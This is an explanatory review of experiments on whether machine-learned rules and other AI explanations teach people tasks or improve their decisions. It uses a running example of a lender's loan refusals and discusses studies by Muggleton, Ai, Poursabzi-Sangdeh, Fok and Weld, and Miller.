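*Rule2Text* (2025) used three language models to turn rules into ordinary prose. An algorithm called AMIE had learned the rules from large databases of facts. Human raters found the explanations encouragingly accurate and clear, though complicated rules remained difficult. The best results came from asking the model to reason step by step and telling it what type of thing each variable stood for. A longer follow-up, also called *Rule2Text* (2025), reported promising agreement between human raters and a language model used to judge the explanations.

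Readers seem to like explanations written by language models. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated these explanations of a system that detects fake reviews higher than highlighted words on all six measures. The difference was largest for understandability (1.29 standard deviations) and smallest for mental effort (0.66). But these ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the written explanations were compared with highlighting, which is much less informative than a rule.

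There seems to be no published experiment that gives some people a learned rule and others a language model's version of it, then tests which group applies it more accurately. The closest evidence is informal and comes from pilot studies for the alien experiments, where Lage and colleagues found that people seemed to follow rules more easily when they were laid out as rules than when they were written as paragraphs. Those paragraphs predate modern language models, which might write better ones.

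Rewriting a rule can also introduce errors. A language model could easily turn "no proof of guarantor(ana)" into "Ana has no guarantor", which reads better but misstates the original. Lenders that send out such text should keep the trace next to it so that a clerk can compare the two.

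## Experiments on whether learned rules teach people

A loan officer can follow a rule in front of her and still decide no better without it. Donald Michie wanted learning systems to do more than produce readable rules. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards he set in 1988. Learning is weak if a system's predictions improve with more data. It is strong if the system also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. It is ultra-strong if the system can also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the training data.

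Ana's lender has a strong learner, because the learner outputs rules. Nobody can tell from the rules alone whether it is ultra-strong, since that depends on what people learn from them. In four studies, learned rules helped people a great deal with an invented chemistry problem, helped with one strategy in a board game but hurt with another, and made no significant difference to scores in lessons on sorting and fault-finding. Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid worked on all four studies, so replication by other researchers would be valuable.

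### Measuring what an explanation teaches

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turn Michie's highest standard into a subtraction:

```
explanatory effect  =    mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation
                       − mean score of people who studied only examples
```

Both groups study their material briefly and then answer questions about new cases without looking back at it. The test is otherwise like a simulation task.

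Suppose Ana's lender has ten trainees. Five of them study twenty past decisions, and the other five study the two rules. Each trainee then says what the right decision would be on ten new applications:

| Material studied | Scores out of 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |
| The two rules | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 |

The explanatory effect is 8 − 6 = +2, so the rules are beneficial. If the lender had taught a theory of forty rules instead and the trainees had averaged 5, the effect would be −1 and the explanation would be harmful, because the trainees would have learned more from examples alone. With real data, the lender would also need a statistical test to check that the difference wasn't due to chance.

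An experiment's result depends on the task as well as the explanation. If people can easily work out a rule from examples, even a perfect explanation can improve their scores only slightly.

### Names and invented predicates

Muggleton and colleagues tested how much meaningless names like "inv1" hinder readers. They recruited 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students studied four programs that defined the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program called its relation "p", so the students had to work out what it meant.

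Each student saw two programs with an extra predicate, p1, and two without it. p1 meant "parent", and it cut the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. Two of those rules defined p1 as "father or mother", and the third linked two people through a chain of three p1 steps.

Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules. Others saw "q1" and "q2", with two-letter codes in place of people's names. For each program, students answered seven questions, such as whether the relation held between two particular people.

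Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar names made the programs easier to understand. The extra predicate didn't help in general. It came closest to helping with the great-grandparent relation, among students who saw unfamiliar names and weren't asked to think of a name for "p" until afterwards, but that effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Lage and colleagues' alien experiments also suggest that a new concept can shorten a theory without making it easier to read.

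Students who worked out what a program meant did much better on the questions:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Muggleton and colleagues point out that being able to use a rule could help people name it, rather than the name helping them use the rule. They also asked some students to name the relation before answering the questions, and this didn't raise scores, so the name looks more like a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

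The ancestor program was short but the hardest for students, who averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on it, compared with 5.7 to 6.2 on the others. With the extra predicate, it has two main rules: X is an ancestor of Y if X is Y's parent, and X is an ancestor of Y if X is the parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. The second rule uses the relation it defines, so a reader may have to apply it several times to answer one question. Students always saw this program last, so tiredness may account for some of the gap, but the number of rules is a poor guide to difficulty when rules refer to themselves.

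Muggleton and colleagues suggest that if a predicate has no name and the user can't quickly think of one, the system could show examples of where it holds. For "inv1", the lender's system could list a few applicants who meet the condition and a few who don't. A better solution is for someone at the lender to name the predicate before Ana sees it.

### A rule that students could use but not find

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested directly for ultra-strong learning. They disguised the grandparent relation as a chemistry problem about which combinations of invented substances are "exothermic". The ILP system Metagol learned four rules for the relation from a few labelled examples.

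The participants were 43 undergraduates with a good background in Prolog. Twenty-two first tried to work out the rule from the same examples and took a test of seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a similar test. The other 21 first did an unrelated task, so that they would spend about as much time and effort, and then saw Metagol's rules and took the test.

Thirteen of the 22 tried to write down a rule, and only one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out when they compared scores:

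| Group | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| The same students after seeing the rules | 5.24 |
| Students who saw the rules without first trying to find them | 4.33 |

Comparing different people, as the formula requires, gives an explanatory effect of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57. Scores within the first group improved more, by 3.48, but those students had already taken one test and spent time on the examples. The examples-only mean leaves out the one successful student, whose perfect score would raise it only from 1.76 to about 2.0.

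Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large and hard to attribute to chance. But the students who saw only examples may have given up. Five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points on average. A mean below that suggests that many students answered "don't know" or left questions blank.

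The result also depends on the disguise. Most people would recognise grandparents in an ordinary family tree almost at once, so they would learn little from Metagol's rules. The experiment shows that some relations are hard to spot in unfamiliar data but easy to apply once stated. That could matter a great deal in science, where the data are often unfamiliar. It is less relevant to lending, where officers already know what a low income is.

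### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues moved from classifying things to playing a game, where a good move depends on what happens afterwards. They used an ILP system called MIPlain to learn how to win at noughts and crosses when playing first. MIPlain's rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rules for winning in two moves are:

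```
win_2(A, B)  ← move(A, B), win_2_1(B)
win_2_1(B)   ← number_of_pairs(B, x, 2), number_of_pairs(B, o, 0)
```

A move from board A to board B is good if it leaves X with two pairs and O with none, because O can block only one pair and X then completes the other.

Winning in three moves takes more planning. X first makes a single pair, which forces O to block, and then makes a move that creates two pairs.

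Explanations of these rules had no consistent effect on students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school or online workers. Ai and colleagues suspect that most of the adults already played too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people would notice that the territories correspond to the nine squares of noughts and crosses.

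Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five of which they could win in one move, five in two moves and five in three. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. Half of them also saw pictures and short texts, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why one move was right and the other wrong. Finally, everyone played rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

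Ai and colleagues analysed 58 online workers, 29 in each group, whose first scores were not unusually high or low. Explanations made no significant difference to winning in one move. They helped people win in two moves (p = 0.028) but made them worse at winning in three (p = 0.005). The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because only the harm would still be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. A separate test on students at the University of Bamberg had seven people in one group and two in the other, which was too few to draw conclusions.

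People also had to describe their strategies in words and found this very hard. Among online workers with explanations, two of 37 descriptions of a two-move win met the standard for a good answer, compared with one of 33 among those without. Students with explanations gave nine good answers out of 23. Nobody gave a good description of a three-move win. A person can evidently choose a winning move without being able to say why it wins, so tests of performance and explanation may give different results for the same person.

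### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern of help and harm with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation falls outside the window if its rules are too complex to learn or take too much effort to apply. Michie's earlier version of the idea, the "human window", described programs whose balance of storage and computation suits people.

The limit on learning treats a student as someone searching through possible theories. Suppose a theory has n rules, each built from one of m templates, with at most j conditions. There are m ways to choose a template for a rule. The rule then has up to 1 + j places for predicates, one in its conclusion and j in its conditions, and any of p predicates can go in each place. The number of possible theories is therefore:

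```
one rule:   m × p^(1+j)
n rules:    (m × p^(1+j))^n  =  m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

MIPlain used four templates with at most two conditions, and the calculation counts two predicates, one for making a move and one for counting pairs. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule:

| Rules in the theory | Possible theories |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

Ai and colleagues conjecture that every group of people has a limit to what it can learn, and that a theory beyond this limit does harm because people learn only part of it. For example, someone who remembers to make a pair but forgets the next step may pass up a better move that they would have found without the theory.

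The limit on effort concerns what people must keep in mind while they apply a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting symbols. A variable costs 1, and a statement costs 1 plus the cost of everything in its brackets. A board costs 10, for its name and nine squares. The total cost of using a program is the sum for every statement that comes up while it runs. Finding one legal move, for example, costs 34:

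```
move(board, S)           1 + 10 + 1   =  12
move(board, new board)   1 + 10 + 10  =  21
success                                   1

--
total                                    34
```

They then compare the total with the effort needed for a solution that uses as few ready-made concepts as possible. In noughts and crosses, this solution uses only "make a move" and "is this game won?", so the player has to imagine the opponent's replies. Counting pairs makes this unnecessary. It saves effort on wins in two or three moves but not on a win in one, where the player only has to look for a move that completes a line. According to the conjecture, an explanation that saves no effort can't help.

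The conjecture fits the results for the 58 online workers:

| Win in | Rules to learn | Saves effort? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No | No benefit | No significant difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Better |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Harm | Worse |

This is weaker support than it looks. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on learning from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe, which gave about two rules for the online workers and four for the students. They then used that limit to explain why seven rules did harm in the same experiment. A fair test would estimate the limit with one group of people and predict the results of another. The evidence for the limit on effort is the lack of a detected benefit for one-move wins, but people may have had little to learn about those.

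The general idea is still plausible, and others have had similar ideas. Chess experts struggled to understand the large decision trees that an early program learned for endgames. A later ILP system for endgames limited each definition to between five and nine rules, based on an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

If the window exists, developers have a reason to teach a long theory in parts. Ai and colleagues also propose finding out what a learner has misunderstood. In one example, a participant blocked an opponent instead of taking an immediate win, and Metagol learned a program for this mistaken strategy from that one move. A tutor could use such a program to choose the next explanation.

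### Teaching in a better order

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether people learn a complex task better if they learn one of its parts first. The task was sorting numbers, which they disguised as fruit of unknown weight that participants could compare on a balance scale.

The part that people could learn separately was merging, which combines two rows of fruit that are already in order. A person compares the first fruit in each row, moves the lighter one to a new row and repeats. An efficient method called merge sort uses nothing else:

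```
start:            4   6   5   2   3   1
merge in pairs:   4 6     2 5     1 3
merge again:      2 4 5 6         1 3
merge again:      1 2 3 4 5 6
```

Ai and colleagues recruited 124 online workers and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Some learned merging before sorting, and the others learned sorting first. Within each order, about half saw explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned. Nobody saw explanations of sorting. Everyone took a final sorting test, scored by how closely their answers matched the correct order.

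People who learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting, and they didn't increase the benefit of learning merging first.

Ai and colleagues attribute the effect of order to the size of the search. An ILP system that already has a definition of merging needs three rules for sorting instead of five. It has to choose from eight predicates instead of six, but the shorter theory has a larger effect on the size of the search. In their simplified calculation, the number of possibilities falls from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 8³ = 512.

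A simpler explanation is that people who learned merging first had practised sorting just before the final test, while the others had practised it earlier and then moved on to merging. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such effects. Repeating the experiment with a day's delay before the test would help to check this.

They also looked at how people sorted. They compared the pairs of fruit that each person weighed, and the order in which they weighed them, with the steps of 24 sorting programs. The table shows the method that became more common in each group:

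| Learned first | Explanations of merging | Method | Share of answers, training → test | People who used it at least once, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | Quick sort | 17.5% → 23.8% | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Merging | No | Merge sort | 2.5% → 10.0% | 2 → 9 of 20 |
| Sorting | Yes | Dictionary sort | 5.0% → 13.8% | 4 → 10 of 20 |
| Sorting | No | Insertion sort | 18.4% → 24.3% | 7 → 18 of 19 |

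Quick sort picks one fruit, divides the others into a lighter pile and a heavier pile, and repeats this with each pile. Insertion sort puts one fruit at a time into its place in a growing row, and dictionary sort does the same but finds the place by repeatedly halving the row. Ai and colleagues conclude that people who learned merging first rediscovered efficient methods that computer scientists use. They also conclude that explanations helped people adopt a better method, because quick sort answers scored higher than the other answers in the same group (0.834 against 0.729, where 1 is perfect).

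The numbers of people in the last column exaggerate the change, because the training had four sorting questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use a method at least once. The shares of answers rose by only six to nine percentage points. Ai and colleagues also checked many methods and highlighted the most striking results. Merge sort, the most impressive rediscovery, became more common among people who had seen no explanations. Some people probably found better methods for themselves, but the evidence that explanations helped them do so is weak.

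The lack of any effect on merging scores is consistent with the cognitive window, since the learned rules for merging were no easier to apply than the simplest solution. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Explanations written by language models

In these studies, people wrote the texts or templates that turned learned rules into explanations. This takes experts' time, and the explanations may make sense only to experts. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work with language models.

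The task was to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test splits the suspect gates evenly. With eight suspects, a four-four split always leaves four, while a one-seven split may leave seven. The ILP system Hopper learned a program that finds the most even split.

Two language models trained on computer code described the program in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models then scored the explanations from 1 to 10, and the researchers checked the best ones before using them.

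The judges scored the new method's explanations higher than ones from a language model that hadn't seen the learned program. For the Island Game and merging, they also preferred the new method's explanations to the templates from the earlier studies.

Ai and colleagues then recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144 of them. During training on circuits, 40 people received no explanation, 62 received explanations from the language models and 42 received short explanations by experts. The researchers then tested everyone on circuits and on two related tasks, finding faults in water systems and searching an ordered list, to see whether the strategy carried over.

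Ai and colleagues had registered their main analysis in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most favourable comparison afterwards. It found no significant difference between the three groups on any task:

| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 0.32 |
| Water flow | 0.85 |
| Searching a list | 0.41 |

The system had not shown ultra-strong learning by Michie's standard, but the explanations may still have helped. With groups of 40 and 62, an improvement of a third of a standard deviation would go undetected more often than not.

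Ai and colleagues then explored the data further by looking only at the 56 people who did well on their first circuit question. Among them, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given none (by 1.08 standard deviations) and those given explanations from language models (by 0.97). People given the language models' explanations did no better than people given none.

These differences are large, but they come from about 19 people per group and a comparison that wasn't part of the registered analysis. Results for the other two tasks are even less reliable. In the list-search task, expert explanations seemed to help strong starters who read slowly, but on the harder water problems they seemed to help strong starters who read quickly. This reversal may well be due to chance. The finding is a good reason for a new experiment on short explanations, but it doesn't yet establish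 that they work.

Ai and colleagues blame the length of the language models' explanations. The expert text on choosing a test has about 40 words and tells people to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. A language model's version has more than 300 words. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explains in five steps how to use them. These names are more meaningful than "inv1", but readers still have to learn four new concepts to understand one simple idea.

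Length may not have been the only problem, because another explanation used in the experiment seems to reverse a relation. The expert text divides the gates by grouping those whose current all goes to the test point, whereas the language model's text groups those that get all their current from it. Both instructions split a simple chain of gates the same way, but they can split a circuit with branches differently, so someone who carefully followed the language model's version could still choose the wrong test.

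The judges did not protect against mistakes like this. Ai and colleagues describe another explanation, not used with participants, that was wrong for circuits in general. The three judges gave it 6, 8 and 9 out of 10. Their criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which probably favoured long answers. The judges used the expert texts as reference answers, so they never scored them against the language models' texts. But their high scores for the new explanations clearly did not predict what people would learn. Ana's lender shouldn't rely on a language model to decide which explanation its officers or applicants would find most useful.

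### Mastering a task and understanding a decision

These experiments measure whether people get better at a task. Ana wants to know why the lender refused her, and she can keep the trace in front of her. A theory too long to memorise might therefore make people worse at the task but still give her a usable explanation. A theory could also be easy to learn without explaining her refusal, since someone could memorise both of the lender's rules without knowing which facts about Ana were on record.

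The tasks also had answers that were certainly correct. Metagol's rules described the invented chemistry exactly, and MIPlain's winning moves did win, so learning the system's rules meant learning the task. At the lender, the learned rules can be wrong, so a trainee could master them and still repeat their mistakes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes between understanding the task, understanding how the model decides, and understanding where the model goes wrong. It argues on theoretical grounds that explanations drawn from a model can show people how it decides, but can't teach them the task or reveal the model's errors unless people bring some knowledge of their own.

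## Experiments on decisions made with rule-based advice

Loan officers who review the lender's refusals can read the trace while they decide, so they don't have to memorise the rules. But they have to notice when the advice is wrong, and there is little evidence so far that rules help with this. In the experiment closest to the officers' situation, people who saw rules felt that they understood the system better and followed its advice more often, but they didn't make significantly better decisions.

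### Rules for insulin doses

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. An invented system advised a higher or lower dose than usual, based on facts such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw the rule behind it and the rule that would have led to different advice. A third saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had been correct.

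There were two experiments, each with 45 people. The first tested understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants saw 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice and picked the fact that had decided it. The second tested decisions. Participants learned during practice which of their choices were correct, then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice in front of them. The table compares each kind of explanation with none:

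| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the deciding fact | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
| Making the correct decision | No significant difference | No significant difference |

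People therefore learned from the rules which fact mattered, but not how to predict the system. How well they felt they understood it had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007). An officer who says the traces make everything clear may be no better than her colleagues at predicting what the system will advise.

It is more surprising that decisions did not clearly improve, because the system's mistakes came from wrong thresholds. For example, the right dose was lower for more than 17 minutes of planned exercise, but the system lowered it only above 20 minutes. An explanation that shows the threshold should make such a mistake easy to spot, at least for someone who has learned from feedback roughly where the right threshold lies. However, with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

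Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They didn't report right and wrong advice separately, but because each decision had only two possible answers, the totals are enough to calculate the split:

```
wrong advice followed  =  (advice followed + wrong advice given − correct decisions) / 2
```

The system was right two-thirds of the time, so about 10 of the 30 pieces of advice were wrong. Here is an invented example in which rules make someone follow more advice without making more correct decisions:

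| | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Rules | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 17 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

Half of the extra advice that this person follows is wrong. In the real experiment, people with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, so probably a little less than half of the extra advice they followed was wrong.

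The evidence that rules persuade people is weaker than the evidence that examples do. The effect of rules is only just significant, and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rules group who followed a third of the advice. They also wrote the explanations by hand for an invented system, so participants did not read the output of a real rule learner.

### Seeing a model and missing its mistakes

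*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in all. They used linear models rather than rules. Each model predicted the price of a New York flat by adding up an amount for each of its features. The smaller model used two features, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the larger one used eight. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the prediction. The models gave the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model looked.

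People who saw the small model's workings were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the large model's output, and this made their estimates less accurate. In the first two experiments, people with a model's help estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than people without it, but they would have done even better by copying the model. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst at predicting its output, following it and estimating prices.

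Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed people an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overpriced it badly, because each extra bathroom added $350,000 whatever the number of bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked might be expected to catch this more easily, but in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting it:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Correcting the bad prediction with a visible model |
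|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first estimated every price on their own | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The likely reason is that people studying the numbers paid less attention to the flat. The fourth experiment supports this, since a sentence pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the harm. It also makes another explanation less likely. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate, and those who guessed well might have stuck too closely to that high figure. But the harm also appeared in the fourth experiment, where people didn't have to guess the output.

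These results may not apply in full to rules. Applying a linear model takes arithmetic, whereas a short trace lists a few conditions, which might leave people more attention for the case. People also use rules and linear models differently. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who could see rules correctly predicted a model's output for mushrooms 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see a linear model's weights. But people given rules did significantly worse when the rules were hidden, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wine data, people working from memory did better with weights than with rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees and rule lists among the models that still need testing.

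The distinction between predicting a model and catching its mistakes does apply to rules. The model made the bad prediction because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and no display of its workings could show people what was missing. Ana's traces have the same gap. Neither rule includes savings, so an officer who concentrates on the traces could overlook a large savings account on the next page of the application. The lender could cheaply try the precautions from the last two experiments by having officers form a view before they see the advice and by flagging unusual applications. Both direct attention to the case, so they could plausibly help with advice from any kind of model.

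### People and AI together

When people and AI do well together, the explanation may not be the reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with an AI's help. According to Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. Weld worked on both papers.

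Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a broader picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the estimates as new work appears. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations:

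| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice thus usually helps people, but they usually still do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The newer estimate of this loss has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, and excluding unusual experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20, so it is clearer that there is a loss than how large it is.

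The newer figures are the best guide to AI assistance in general, but they cover only generative AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues excluded rule-based decision aids. The 2024 figures come mostly from older kinds of AI, which are closer to a rule learner. The same pattern appears in both sets of studies, which barely overlap, so the lender should expect it too until its own tests show otherwise.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the benefit of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI systems were right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and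 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the lender may gain more from assigning experienced officers to reviews than from improving the layout of its traces.

The two meta-analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by a larger margin when the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002). The newer finding rests on more data, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

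### Do explanations simply persuade?

One account of these results is that an explanation makes advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion in *Towards the New XAI* from earlier work, including Bansal and colleagues' study. They note that explanations can make people's decisions more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

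Persuasion could also account for the newer meta-analysis's result on explanations. If an AI is better than people at a task, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their scores above what they would get alone, even if they understand nothing new. To rule this out, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

Persuasion can't fully account for how explanations affect decisions, though. Seeing how the small price model worked didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary flats. Explanations can also add useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive texts in which all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In a second experiment, on judging sentiment, explanations added little to what people could already see for themselves, and their decisions barely improved.

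The officer reviewing Ana's application may lean towards accepting her, then see two traces that both end in "refuse". If the traces persuade the officer without helping her judge the application, she will change her mind just as readily when a trace is based on a clerk's typing error. The lender can test this by planting errors in old applications and showing the traces to only half of its officers. If those officers uphold more of the wrong refusals than the others do, the traces are doing harm, even if those officers also uphold more of the right ones.

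### Advice that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they make it easier to check whether the advice is right. In their example, an AI advises a person that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. People can then gain from the advice even if the AI is worse at mazes than they are, because they can accept its good paths and ignore the others.

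For many problems in computer science, finding a solution can take a very long time but checking one is quick. Most tasks in research on explanations aren't like this. For example, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive shows how the AI reached its answer, but the reader still has to judge the review.

Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer:

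| Could people check the answer? | Results | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| No | 21 | No, in all 21 |
| No | 3 | Yes, but perhaps not because of the explanations |

The fit looks almost perfect, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. The five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, such as mazes and trivia questions. One of the 21 failures was a lending task where the explanation showed each feature's importance. The list doesn't describe any of the explanations as if-then rules, so it isn't direct evidence of how well traces would work.

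A trace is easy to check in some respects and impossible in others:

| What the officer wants to know about Ana | How far the trace helps |
|---|---|
| Does the refusal follow from the rules? | She can confirm it in seconds |
| Are the facts on record correct? | She knows which facts to check, but has to look at payslips or phone Ana's brother |
| Would Ana fail to repay? | It doesn't show this |

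In the second row, traces have a real advantage over a bare "refuse". An officer who sees "no proof of guarantor(ana)" can check within minutes whether a guarantee exists, which she might never think to do without the trace.

Even then, her check can show that a trace is wrong but not that the decision is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that if an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze might still have another way out. Similarly, finding the guarantee defeats Ana's payment trace but not her refusal, because the income rule still applies.

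The third row shows a limit on what any explanation can do. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, so nobody could tell from them that one borrower will repay and the other will default. They therefore object to measures of reliance, such as Schemmer and colleagues' rates, that count following the advice as right for one borrower and wrong for the other. They would instead judge whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the system. This is a fairer standard for a single decision, but the lender would need good records of past performance to apply it.

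Under the verification account, rules do have an advantage when they define the right answer. If a housing charity's policy is to give grants to every family with three children and an income below a set limit, a trace with correct facts proves that a family qualifies.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes replacing recommendations with evidence for and against each option, leaving the decision to the person. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and tells you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it justifies its own recommendation and offers little help with any alternative.

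He also criticizes interpretable models. He grants that they help people understand the machine's decision, but says people still have to work out for themselves how the other options compare. He draws on research in which doctors who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. Doctors who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it did best.

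Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea by asking 302 people to decide whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For each price band, the system calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against it. It used a standard measure called the weight of evidence:

```
weight of a fact for option h  =  log( P(fact | h) / P(fact | not h) )
```

Suppose that 40% of the lender's borrowers who defaulted had missed an earlier payment, compared with 10% of those who repaid. A missed payment then has a weight of log(0.4/0.1), or about +1.4, in favour of "will default". If 5% of defaulters and 20% of those who repaid had a guarantor, a guarantor has a weight of about −1.4. The two weights cancel out if missed payments and guarantors are independent both among defaulters and among those who repaid.

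One group in the experiment saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer:

| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
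| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Showing people evidence for every option gave the best error score, which penalises confident wrong answers, and took no longer than the other versions. But the AI was wrong on half the questions, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with the ordinary recommendation, showing evidence for every option prevented at most 21 mistakes per 100 cases where the AI was wrong and caused about 7 per 100 where it was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would give more correct answers with the ordinary recommendation.

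People can also follow misleading evidence as readily as a misleading recommendation. In a follow-up with 95 other people, the evidence for one high-priced house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everybody chose medium.

Accuracy results were less encouraging in a newer experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026). In it, 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who received one, and they took longer (48.5 seconds per decision, versus 28.9 for a recommendation alone).

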